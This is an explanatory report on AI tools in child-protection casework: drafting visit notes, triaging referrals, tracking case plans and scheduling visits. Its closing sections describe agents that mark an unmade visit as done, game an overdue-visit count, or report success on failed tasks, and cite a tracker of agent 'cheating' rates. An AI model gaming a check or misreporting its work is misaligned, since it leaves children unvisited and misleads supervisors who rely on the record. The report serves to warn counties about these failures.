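1. Check the draft on the day of the visit. Before opening it, Hanley should jot down the four or five things that mattered most. She can then look for each of them in the draft, which is the cheapest way to find an omission. Had she done this after the second visit, Teresa's request for help with Odete would have been on her list. If she reads the draft first, it may replace her own memory of what was important.

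2. Use source links for anything serious. A source link is a pointer from a statement in a draft to the recording, document or data field it came from. Hanley should play the linked passage for every statement about harm, health, money or who said what. A link shows only where the software claims to have found something, so she has to listen and not just see that a link exists. In Dumfries and Galloway and in Newcastle City Council, staff copy the finished note into a separate case system, which may break the links. For the most serious statements, the worker should paste the relevant lines of the transcript into the record as well, after correcting them against the audio.

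3. Keep the client's own words. "Some mornings I can't get up" is shorter than the draft's version and tells a doctor more. The note should separate what people said, what Hanley saw and what she thinks. Where possible, she should read the important parts back to Teresa, through an interpreter if necessary. North Tyneside and Northumberland went further in a pilot that Research in Practice describes, in which children and families helped to write the record on a tablet during the meeting and could receive a copy straight away. This won't work when a violent partner might read the copy.

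4. Mark the text that AI drafted. The label should name the tool and the person who checked the note, and show whether she used the recording or only her memory. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI-written care records to be clearly identifiable, according to CASCAIDr. Dumfries and Galloway, meanwhile, asks managers to make sure that records don't look as though AI produced them. Its purpose is sensible, because a note should read as an account of one particular child. But rewriting also removes the stiff style that might have warned a later reader, so the more natural the prose, the more the record needs a label.

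5. Save both the draft and the signed version. A comparison shows what Hanley changed, and if Teresa disputes a sentence, it shows whether the software or Hanley wrote it. The draft still contains the false statement about the stove, so it should sit outside the main file, where no agent can search it. The county can delete it on a fixed date unless someone has disputed the note.

6. Carry every correction to every copy. The case system should list where each note has gone, including the assessment, the plan, the nursery and the adult team. When Hanley corrects the sentence about the stove, each recipient should get the correction and a reason for it. The old sentence should stay in the version history, marked as wrong, because someone may need to know what the supervisor had read when she stepped up the plan. Any AI summary that used the old note has to go, and the tool should write a new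 one from the corrected file.

All this could take 15 or 20 minutes for a long visit. A county that can't spare the time should use the tool for fewer notes instead of checking all of them badly.

### What a monthly audit can miss

Managers often want an audit as a second safeguard. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose Hanley's office produces 400 AI-drafted notes a month and 5% of them, or 20, contain a serious error. If the caseworkers catch and correct 70% of these, or 14, the other 6 reach the case record.

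Each month a manager picks 20 signed notes at random and compares them with the recordings. Six bad notes in 400 is 1.5%, so the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.985^20, or about 74%. The audit therefore finds nothing in roughly three months out of four, even though six families have a serious error on file.

A clean audit also says little about how well staff are checking, as the same calculation shows for other catch rates.

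| Share of serious errors that caseworkers catch | Errors left in 400 notes | Chance that an audit of 20 notes finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | About 90% |
| 70% | 6 | About 74% |
| 50% | 10 | About 60% |

An office that misses half of its serious errors would still pass most of its audits. The manager would need to check nearly 160 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six errors. At 40 minutes of audio each, that is more than 100 hours of listening a month, compared with about 13 hours for 20 notes.

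She can learn more from the same number of checks by combining the monthly results. Over a year she would check 240 notes, with only about a 2% chance of finding no errors. She would expect to find three or four. From those she could roughly estimate how many errors had reached the record (here, 72), but a year is a long time for a family to wait.

She could find problems faster by choosing some of the 20 notes from visits where errors are more likely or more harmful, such as those with several speakers, an interpreter or an injured child. She should keep these separate from the random ones when she estimates the overall error rate. She could also plant known errors in test drafts to see how many her staff catch, or ask a few clients each month to go through their notes with someone other than their caseworker. Teresa, for example, could tell within a minute that she never said anything about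 the stove.

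## Sorting referrals and ranking urgency

Hanley could correct the sentence about the stove because she had been in the kitchen. But when Caio's teacher first phones, nobody from the county has met the family, and Teresa doesn't know about the call. The supervisor has a few minutes to decide, using the intake worker's summary and the county's existing records. Software can change her decision at this point even if it doesn't make the decision itself.

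### Summaries, scores and queues

"Triage tool" can mean software that does any of the jobs below.

| Job | In the Duarte case | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a referral | It turns the teacher's call into four lines | Which facts the supervisor weighs. If the eleven missed days drop out, she has only hunger and a bruise to go on |
| Scoring it | It puts "14 out of 20" beside the call | Whether a rule applies, such as "investigate everything above 17" |
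| Ordering the queue | It puts Caio 38th of 40 | When somebody reads about him, or whether anybody does |

Summarizing referrals easily turns into scoring, ranking or deciding them. A summary that opens with "low concern" is already a score, and sorting referrals by score creates a queue. If a rule sets a cut-off score, the software in effect makes the decision unless someone overrules it. A county that has approved only summaries should therefore keep verdicts such as "low concern" out of the summary template.

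### The Disclosure and Barring Service's summaries

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Employers must refer staff who may have caused harm. In October 2026 the DBS published a record of a tool that summarises these referrals. UK public bodies write such records to a common standard, meant to help them be open about the tools they use in decisions affecting the public, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* (2023).

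*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. The record lists three models, all of which run on Amazon's cloud. An Amazon model searches the evidence, an Nvidia model writes captions for images, and an open-weight OpenAI model writes the text. Together they produce a PDF of key points, each with a citation to its source document. The system automatically attaches the PDF to every referral that arrives through the online portal, when a caseworker first opens the case.

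The caseworker still makes the decision. According to DBS guidance, staff at this stage decide whether a case falls within the service's legal powers. They look for evidence that the person has done something relevant or poses a risk of harm, and has worked or might work in a role the law covers. Only cases that pass go on to the next stage.

The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of no more than 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. The tool is now in public beta, meaning staff use it on live cases while development continues. A team of about 16 people uses it to handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, which is about 75 cases per person, or two hours per case if they do no other work.

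Illingworth points out that the DBS has not published an accuracy figure. Even a perfect result on 140 cases would leave a lot of room for error. If the tool left out something serious in 2% of cases, there would still be about a 6% chance of finding no such omission in 140. At 1,200 cases a month, a 2% rate would mean 24 referrals with a serious omission each month. The training cases were also capped at 60 pages, and a search can miss more in a longer file.

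The record lists over-reliance as one of five risks. The DBS responds with training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth objects that this amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. That is a little unfair, because a caseworker who reads the whole file has a complete safeguard. But if she does so every time, the summary saves her little time.

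### Why a check on the summary can't find a missing page

The record also lists inaccuracies and omissions as a risk, and the DBS relies partly on automated checks to control it. One check tests whether each statement follows from the evidence, and another tests whether the summary uses only information from the passages the search retrieved.

Suppose a school refers a teaching assistant and sends 60 pages. An AI agent that searches the pages by meaning usually turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of a question such as "What harm does the referral allege?" On page 41, a lunchtime supervisor mentions that the teaching assistant twice drove a pupil home alone. The search misses this because she doesn't call it harm and the scan is poor.

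The writing model never receives page 41. It writes that the school investigated one complaint and did not uphold it, citing page 12. The automated checks confirm that the sentence matches page 12, and when the caseworker clicks the citation, it opens the right page. Both checks cover only the cited page, so a better check of the same kind wouldn't reveal that page 41 is missing.

The evidence that employers send makes such gaps likely. In *How to make a good quality barring referral*, DBS asks for a dated chronology, first-hand witness statements, the victim's statement and video evidence, but none of the three models is assigned to process video.

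To find an omission, somebody has to compare the summary with the whole file. A simple aid would be a list of every document in the referral, with those the summary doesn't cite marked so the caseworker could open them first. The DBS could also ask staff to read a random sample of files in full before they see the summaries, which would show how often the tool leaves out something important.

### How the Allegheny tool scores a family

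Screening tools have been used for longer and studied far more. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the first automated screening tool in child protection in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how it works. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool for the county and have an interest in a data-analytics company.

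The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. Its developers fitted a statistical model to past referrals. The model uses records of earlier child-protection contacts, along with court, jail, birth and other county service records, for everyone named in the referral. It does not use race. The model scores each child from 1 to 20, but the call screener sees only the highest score in the household.

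Staff could already look up these records before 2016, but they had little guidance on how to use them, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked. The score applies only when staff can choose whether a report is investigated, mainly in allegations of neglect, because state law requires an investigation of the more serious allegations of abuse.

Under the county's rules, if the score is above 17 and a child in the household is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. Another notice recommends closing referrals with low scores and no young children, but staff can investigate those without approval.

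The tool predicts what the county and the courts will do, rather than harm itself. If they have removed some families' children too readily, the model learns to predict more removals for similar families. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks made the related criticism that county data record a parent's use of public services but not therapy paid for privately.

### When the score was wrong

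For a time, a technical fault made the Allegheny tool miscalculate some of its inputs and show call screeners the wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as an unplanned test of the screeners, comparing their decisions with the scores they should have seen.

Staff were more likely to overrule a score that was badly wrong. They also investigated around 30% of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores. When the on-screen instruction was to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise, they investigated 66% of the time. They could spot mistakes because they still had access to the correct records, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). If an agency gives its supervisors a score or a summary without the underlying file, they lose this way of spotting mistakes.

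Staff corrected scores that were too low more consistently than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was too low, they investigated more often than it implied. When it was too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear pattern of correction only in the top band. Human judgement therefore gave less protection to families whose scores were wrongly high. The fault was also a mild test of whether staff can catch errors, since Rittenhouse and colleagues note that it affected few referrals and that most wrong scores were close to the right ones.

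*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the model gave too much weight to history and had no information about context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score. This is reassuring if the concern is over-reliance, but it also means that a county may pay for a tool whose scores mostly don't affect decisions.

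### Racial gaps, with and without staff

Over half of Allegheny's referrals involve a Black child, in a county where 13.5% of people are Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 referrals from before and after the county introduced the tool. Beforehand, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among referrals with the highest scores, it closed about 65% of the gap, probably because the high-risk rule treated similar families alike.

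The researchers also counted misses, which were referrals that staff closed but where the child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell. But this was a comparison over time, not an experiment, and the overall gap in investigations widened again in later years. Foster care placement is also the county's own decision, so the study partly judges the tool by the same outcome used to train it.

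In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% if the county had followed the tool's scores alone, compared with 9% when staff made the decisions. County officials told the Associated Press that staff could always override the tool, and called the research hypothetical. Rittenhouse and colleagues make the same objection.

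The objection correctly describes how Allegheny uses its tool, but a county considering letting software sort referrals alone needs to know how the tool would perform on its own. The findings are also compatible, since staff with the tool produced a smaller gap than staff without it, and a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone.

In another critical audit, published in 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that technical choices in the tool were really policy choices. For instance, the tool uses the highest score in a household, which counts against large families, and a parent's juvenile probation record counts against them permanently. Families also complained that diagnoses in health records seemed to raise their scores. Those complaints led to a US Justice Department review in 2023, according to *Predictive analytics in child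 welfare*, an article by the technology contractor CAI.

The county has updated the model several times and commissioned an independent evaluation. The evaluation suggested that decisions had become more accurate, particularly for white children, but it covered only 17 months of referrals. The updates and the evaluation have not resolved the complaint about large families, because screeners still see only the highest score. The tool appears to remain in use in 2026, in its third version. By contrast, Oregon stopped using its own tool and California dropped plans for one, both partly because of concerns about race.

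### The Colorado trial

The best evidence that a score can protect children comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial, which followed 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. The group that developed Allegheny's tool also developed this one, and both predicted removal within two years. Comparing a randomly chosen child who later went into care with a randomly chosen child who did not, the Colorado tool would score the first higher about 76% of the time.

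A team of about six social workers met each weekday morning to go through new referrals. For each one, they heard the whole allegation read aloud before somebody looked up the family on the tool. The tool showed scores for a random half of households and nothing for the rest, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The team could ignore the score and had no cut-off to follow.

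The score was based only on the family's history, not on the allegation. In the Duartes' case, it would not have reflected Caio's bruise. Managers therefore trained staff with examples of when to override the score, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse about a child with no history.

Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records, which come from doctors rather than the county. Among 3,431 children from the trial's first year, those whose team could see a score had 29% fewer admissions for injuries, about 0.15 per child instead of 0.21. The share of families that the county investigated did not change, but the teams chose better which ones to visit.

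High-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated than before, so they didn't do this by following the scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved staff some of the work of piecing together a family's past, and that they paid more attention to the new allegation, all the children in the home and who had custody. When Grimon and Mills modelled a county that followed the scores alone, it was no better at preventing harm and was less equitable.

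The size of the effect is uncertain, as a 95% confidence interval based on the published standard error runs from a fall of about 6% to one of about 51%. Grimon and Mills had not planned to limit the hospital analysis to the first year, though they report that the result holds for the whole sample. They also found that the tool halved racial differences in harm, but fewer than 4% of the children, about 170, were recorded as Black. The developers of the Allegheny tool led the research programme that included the trial.

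The county made the scores available for every referral as soon as the trial ended. Grimon and Mills report the same 29% in a later version of the paper, but neither version covers what the county has done with the tool since.

A second trial had similar results, through a different mechanism. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services rose for the children with the highest scores, and later reports of maltreatment fell. They found no sign that racial gaps had widened. However, a drop in reports is weaker evidence than a drop in injuries, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that a neighbour or teacher might have reported.

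In both trials, people received a numerical score and still made the decision themselves. A county can therefore learn very little from these trials about an agent that orders the queue by itself, or about a language model that reads the referral and proposes a level of urgency.

### What 90% means for 1,000 referrals

Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals, of which 50 are urgent. Its tool flags 45 of the urgent ones (90%) and misses five. It also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%). The supervisor therefore has 140 flagged referrals, of which only about a third are urgent.

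This tool is 90% accurate, but a tool that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate, because 950 of the 1,000 referrals aren't urgent. The county should instead ask the supplier for the number of misses and false flags, and how common urgent cases were in its test. If 10 referrals in 1,000 were urgent, the same tool would flag 108, and only nine of those would be urgent.

The county can usually move the cut-off, and the figures below, which are also invented, show the kind of exchange it would be making.

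| Cut-off | Urgent cases flagged | Other cases flagged | Total flagged | Urgent cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 35 | 38 | 73 | 15 |
| As above | 45 | 95 | 140 | 5 |
| Loose | 49 | 285 | 334 | 1 |

Moving from the middle row to the loose one identifies four more children in danger but also flags 190 more families whose cases aren't urgent. Whether that is justified depends on how being flagged affects a family.

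A false flag does the Duartes no harm if it only makes the supervisor read the referral this morning instead of this afternoon. If it leads to an unannounced visit, Teresa may spend weeks afraid of losing her children, and she may stop telling her doctor how depressed she is in case it goes on file. The visit also stays on the record, where it can raise the family's score next time. In benefits casework, a flag could stop a family's money, and false flags were part of what ruined parents in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal.

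The harm from a missed urgent referral also depends on what the county does with the referrals the tool doesn't flag. If a supervisor reads all 860 of them within a day, the five urgent ones wait a few hours. If she reads them when she has time, one of those five children may go back to a dangerous home for another week. If the county closes unflagged referrals automatically, nobody visits any of the five children.

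The false flags also delay visits to families who need them. If each unnecessary visit takes half a day, 95 of them use up more than 47 days of a caseworker's time. It therefore makes sense to use a loose cut-off for choosing which referrals to read early, since reading one takes minutes, and to let someone who has read the referral decide whether to visit.

### When a better ranking widens inequality

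In *The Accuracy Trap*, a University of Toronto paper, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue that choosing the most accurate ranking can widen the gap between groups when a county has very few places to give out, even if nobody has made a mistake.

Moon and colleagues imagine 20,000 people in two equal groups. Risk in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, but group A's average is half a standard deviation higher. An agency ranks everyone by a score and helps those at the top. The table shows the share of each group that gets help. Their paper gives the figures for the accurate ranking when there are few places, and the rest follow from the same assumptions.

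| | Places for half of everyone | Places for 5% of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy ranking | A 52%, B 48% | A 5.5%, B 4.5% |
| Perfectly accurate ranking | A 60%, B 40% | A 7.4%, B 2.6% |

The two groups fare almost equally when there are plenty of places and the ranking is noisy, but people in group A are nearly three times as likely to get help when places are few and the ranking is accurate. This is because a bell curve falls away faster and faster towards its end, so two curves a short distance apart look similar near the middle, but far out there are many more people under one than under the other. A noisy ranking masks this difference because selection then depends partly on luck.

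Moon and colleagues express this as a formula for the ratio between the groups' chances, D:

D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Here t is the cut-off score, which rises as places become scarcer. The accuracy ρ (rho) measures how well the score ranks people by risk, from 0 for noise to 1 for a perfect ranking, and Δ (delta) is the gap between the groups' averages. The formula multiplies these three inside an exponential, so a small gap can produce a large ratio when the cut-off and accuracy are both high. Removing bias from the data may shrink Δ, but the exponential still amplifies any gap that remains.

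In a test on 583 families at the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, a language model read 37,201 case notes and judged whether each recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that recorded no progress. Inner-city families averaged 0.443, and families further out averaged 0.385. If the agency gave extra support only to the 5% of families with the highest scores, it would select 9.1% of the inner-city families and 3.2% of the others.

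This evidence is thin because 5% of 583 is about 29 families. Moon and colleagues also varied accuracy only by adding random noise to their existing scores. This shows that a less accurate ranking would narrow the gap, but no one has yet built a more accurate one to test whether the gap would widen. The score measures what caseworkers write, so a worker who records every setback could push her families up the list.

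A wider gap can be fair. If inner-city families are struggling more, they should get more of the support. The gap becomes a problem when the score misses some people's need, as it would for families whose notes are short because nobody has had time to visit them. It also matters whether people want what a higher ranking leads to, since the Duartes would benefit from a higher chance of a nursery place but may not benefit from a higher chance of an investigation.

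Moon and colleagues' argument appears to clash with the results from Allegheny and Colorado, where a tool narrowed racial gaps. The results differ because Moon and colleagues treat human error as random, which gives everyone some chance of being selected. In Colorado, staff without the tool investigated low-risk Black children more often than other low-risk children, and a score that corrected this narrowed the gap. Investigations were also less scarce, since the Colorado county investigated about 30% of referrals and Allegheny investigated 44% of those where staff had a choice.

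A county therefore has to find out which kind of error its staff make before it assumes that a more precise ranking will be fairer. It can also rerun last year's ranking with half as many places to see which families drop out. Moon and colleagues recommend this as a stress test for budget cuts, and they suggest either putting people into broad bands and drawing lots within each band, or increasing the number of places. Drawing lots is reasonable for a parenting course with ten places and forty similar families, but not for children who may be in danger tonight. The county needs enough staff to visit every one of those children.

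### A procedure for triage

1. Test the tool on past referrals before anyone relies on it. The county should choose referrals old enough for it to know what happened next, and use evidence from outside the agency where it can, such as hospital records. Its own outcomes are misleading, because it could only discover harm, or remove a child, where somebody had visited. Two experienced supervisors should also grade a few hundred referrals without seeing the tool's output, including some that the county closed. The results need separate counts for families with little or no history in the county. A score built on past records will tend to rate a newly arrived family as safe because it knows nothing about them.

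2. Keep measuring the misses by re-reading a random sample of the referrals the tool did not flag. As with the audit of case notes, one month's sample reveals little, so a supervisor should combine the results over a year. If 1,000 referrals like those in the example arrive every month and she re-reads 100 unflagged ones each time, she should find about seven misses in a year, out of roughly 60. She can also check some from just below the cut-off, where misses are likelier.

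3. Let staff raise urgency freely. An intake worker who heard the teacher's voice shake should be able to move Caio to the top without giving a reason or asking permission. Moving him down should take a written reason and a second person. Allegheny's rules already lean this way, because staff need approval to close a high-scoring referral but not to investigate a low-scoring one. If staff begin to mark half of all referrals as urgent, the label stops helping anyone, so a manager should watch the monthly share and ask what is worrying them. Staff should also read the allegation before they see any score, as the Colorado teams did.

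4. Set a limit on waiting. A referral close to its time limit should go to the top of the queue, wherever the tool has placed it. Otherwise newer cases can keep pushing it down. If 45 referrals arrive each day and staff can read 40, a queue sorted only by urgency leaves the same kind of family unread day after day. Mental health workers in the United States have complained of something similar. Romeo (2026), in *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients*, reports dangerous delays and missed diagnoses as triage staffing fell and automated systems spread, though it is hard to tell how much of that came from the software and how much from the missing staff. A time limit won't give the county enough people to read 45 referrals, but managers will see five breaches a day and will have to explain them.

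## Tracking case plans and scheduling visits

After the county accepts the referral and Hanley writes the plan, the Duartes' case depends largely on whether people turn up when they should. An AI agent that manages the schedule has six tasks.

| Job | In the Duarte case | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the plan | A visit every two weeks, a doctor for Teresa, a nursery place for Lia | The plan has "bimonthly visits", and the agent books one every two months |
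| Find what is due | Hanley last came 12 days ago, and nobody has assessed Odete | The agent counts from a visit that Hanley cancelled |
| Rank it against legal deadlines and staff time | Hanley has 15 hours of visits due and 12 hours free | It postpones whichever visits take longest |
| Book it | Tuesday at ten, with a Portuguese interpreter | It books Hanley but not the interpreter |
| Contact the family | A text to Teresa | The text goes to her old number |
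| Notice when something did not happen | There is no visit note by Tuesday evening | It assumes the visit took place because the appointment has ended |

Ordinary calendar software can calculate due dates and find free slots. A county needs a language model mainly to read free text, such as the goals in a plan and the notes that might show progress towards them.

### Can a model tell whether a plan is on track?

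*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a large child-welfare agency in Toronto. The agency worried that some families stayed involved with it for too long, and wanted to know why. It supplied records of 720 families whose cases had closed by June 2025, after an average of 275 days.

The researchers used service plans and casenotes. Caseworkers draw up a service plan with the family in the first month and review it every six months. The plan contains broad objectives, such as a home where the parents settle conflicts healthily, and specific activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. Casenotes record each visit, call, email and text as it happens. The average family had 73 casenotes.

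Moon and colleagues ran a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on their own machines. They gave it one note and one activity at a time. The model first summarised the note, then gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the summary showed anyone completing or working on the activity.

To check the answers, they picked 100 cases, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. Moon read all 6,031 notes and labelled them by hand, taking the unclear ones to two co-authors who work at the agency. Length is a rough measure of complexity here, since the longer cases more often involved courts, outside services and children living away from home.

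| Length of case | Model agreed with the human label | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes it called relevant | Relevant notes it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model did worse on the two longer groups, mostly because it reported progress where there was none. In a tracking tool, this mistake is more dangerous than missing real progress, because a supervisor who reads that a plan is on track has no reason to check it.

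Some of the mistakes had technical causes. The researchers had replaced names with labels, so the model credited an activity meant for one person to anyone who did it. It matched "enhancing their support system" to almost any mention of support. It also missed a mother's stay in a psychiatric hospital because the note gave only the hospital's initials and the number of a legal form.

Other notes were hard for people too. One plan called for the agency to help two separated parents work with a family mediator. They fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits herself. A manager might not count this as progress on the activity, because mediating isn't the caseworker's job, but caseworkers often do such things to build trust. In another case, a parent kept cancelling visits with a child. The first few cancellations looked harmless, and it became clear only later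 that the parent was not doing what the plan required.

In the longest cases, the plan often went out of date. A plan might still aim for better contact between a parent and child after the parent has been placed under house arrest and can't visit. The notes then stop mentioning the goal because the caseworker is rightly busy with something else.

These accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a county could buy in late 2026. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and was small even then. A current model would probably recognise the hospital, and it could tell the parents apart if it had their real names. It could also read a family's whole file at once and notice a run of cancellations that no single note would show.

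The need for judgement carries over to stronger models. When experienced staff disagree about the right label, a stronger model has no agreed answer to match, though its explanations may be more persuasive. A county that wants to test a newer model should first have two caseworkers label the same notes separately. If they agree on only 85% of the notes, a score of 95% against one caseworker's labels would mostly show that the model had learned that caseworker's habits.

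The agency's staff suggested a more modest use, in which the model flags when recent notes have strayed from the plan. Hanley might see that the last month's notes are mostly about Teresa's new working hours, which the plan doesn't cover, and decide whether to change the plan. A mistaken flag would take up only a few minutes of her time.

### Scheduling rations help

Suppose Hanley has 14 visits due next week. Thirteen take an hour each, including the drive, and the visit to the Duartes takes two because of the interpreter. That makes 15 hours, and she has only 12 available for visits.

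An agent told to complete as many visits as possible will postpone its visits to the Duartes and one other family, because keeping the Duartes' visit would mean postponing three other families. The same calculation applies the following week, so the agent can keep postponing a family's visit because the mother speaks Portuguese.

If the agent's aim is instead to avoid breaking state rules, and those rules require one visit a month, it will treat every second visit to the Duartes as optional. It will drop those visits first, even though Hanley asked for visits every two weeks because she thought the children needed them. Whoever sets the agent's aim therefore decides which families wait, as with the ranking of new referrals.

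Postponing a visit by a week is a decision about risk, because a problem in the home can go unnoticed for longer. If visits are 14 days apart and something goes wrong at a random moment between two of them, the average wait until Hanley next comes is half the gap, or seven days. Postponing the next visit by a week raises the average to ten and a half days and the longest possible wait from two weeks to three. This hardly matters for a family that is doing well, but if somebody in the home has started hitting Caio, the hitting may go on for another week.

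People make serious mistakes with home visits even without software. In April 2023 a father in Surrey, England, took his ten-year-old daughter, Sara Sharif, out of school to educate her at home. Council policy required a home visit within ten working days. Nobody visited in that time, and managers did not notice, according to The Guildford Dragon's report of the official review. BBC's *Council visited wrong home before Sara Sharif's murder* reports that staff went to the wrong house on 7 August. The school had given the council the correct address, according to Schools Week's *Sara Sharif*.

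The council discovered the mistake later that day and decided to wait until September to try again, according to Social Work Today. Sara's father and stepmother murdered her the next day. The review found that she probably already had severe injuries when staff went to the wrong house, so a second attempt that afternoon might have revealed them, though nobody can know whether it would have saved her. An AI agent looking for the next convenient slot could also choose September, without anyone deciding that Sara could wait.

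### Messages that reach the wrong person

A scheduling agent may send far more messages than Hanley would, and it sends them to whatever number is on file.

Suppose Teresa has a new partner who reads her phone. A reminder appears on the locked screen: "Child protection visit Tuesday 10 am. Reply C to cancel." He now knows about the visit and has until Tuesday to tell Caio what to say. If he replies "C", the agent treats the reply as Teresa's, removes the visit and records that the mother cancelled, which may count against her at the review. If the text refers to something Teresa told Hanley in private, her partner may hurt her for it.

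A phone call poses some of the same danger, but Hanley would notice a man's voice, or Teresa sounding strained, and could change the subject. An agent that sends a text and gets no reply can't tell why.

Messages can also reach the wrong person in more ordinary ways. People who are short of money change phone numbers often, and a phone company may give Teresa's old number to a stranger. A calendar invitation can appear on a tablet the whole family shares. If the case system lists both parents as contacts, Lia's father may get a copy of an appointment letter with Teresa's new address on it. Nobody seems to have counted how often social services make such mistakes. Many would never be discovered, because a woman whose partner has read a message may be too frightened to report it.

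### How small errors add up

Booking one visit might take the agent ten steps: open the right file, read how often visits should happen, find the last one, work out the due date, check Hanley's diary, find an interpreter, reserve the slot, look up Teresa's number, send the text and record her reply. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, regardless of whether the others do, all ten will succeed about 82% of the time (0.98^10). In an office that books 200 visits a month, about 37 bookings would contain at least one failure.

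| Success rate of each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 60% |
| 98% | About 82% |
| 99% | About 90% |

In practice, failures at different steps are often linked. If the agent opens another family's file, it may do the next nine steps perfectly for the wrong people, and all ten steps may be logged as successful. Linked failures tend to affect fewer bookings than the calculation suggests, but more goes wrong with each one. A check is therefore most useful early, when it can confirm the right family and the right interval before the agent acts on either.

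### Do agents follow the rules every time?

The closest tests come from customer service. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen AI systems on 555 tasks with simulated customers. All three authors work for Salesforce, which sells such agents. The best system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged an 85.5% success rate over three rounds, but it succeeded in all three rounds on only 78.2% of the tasks.

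If the agent's failures had been independent, about 63% of the tasks would have succeeded in every round. The actual share was higher, so the same tasks tended to fail again. This helps a county, because repeated tests can identify those tasks and staff can keep doing them. One round of testing is not enough, though, because 30 tasks had different results in the second and third rounds.

Agents reach the right result much more often than they follow the required process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including government benefits. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but in only 13.8% did they also follow the rules, such as giving the customer a required notice. The marking was strict, since one missed requirement failed the whole run. Even so, an agent scheduling a visit could fail in the same way, by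 making a correct entry in Hanley's diary without checking that Teresa's number is safe.

Agents can also complete a task with one set of records and fail the same task with another. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a test on 33 types of office task, each in ten versions with different records. A tool-using agent completed at least one version of 33% to 55% of the types, depending on the model it used, but did not complete all ten versions of any type. Those results date from April and newer models may do better, but a successful demonstration with one invented family's tidy records is still weak evidence that an agent can handle other families' cases.

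*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before repeated tests begin, and counting the forbidden actions an agent attempts as well as those it completes. To test scheduling, the county could invent 50 families, including one with an unsafe phone number and one that needs an interpreter, and run the agent on each one several times.

### The visit that never took place

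The most dangerous scheduling mistake is marking a visit done when nobody made it. Suppose Hanley is off sick on Tuesday and the agent marks the visit complete because the appointment time has passed. That turns off the reminder and makes the next visit due two weeks later. The Duartes then go four weeks without a visit, while the file shows one every two weeks. At the three-month review, the supervisor may be reassured by the recorded visit, even though nobody saw Caio that day.

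This can happen by accident. Banerjee and colleagues tested sixteen systems and found 650 runs in which the agent failed the task but still gave an acceptable reply. These were about a tenth of the runs where they checked the reply. The customer would have had no reason to complain at the time.

Agents also cheat, meaning that they satisfy a check without doing the work. If the county judges an agent by the number of overdue visits, marking them done is the easiest way to lower that number. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results.

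| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
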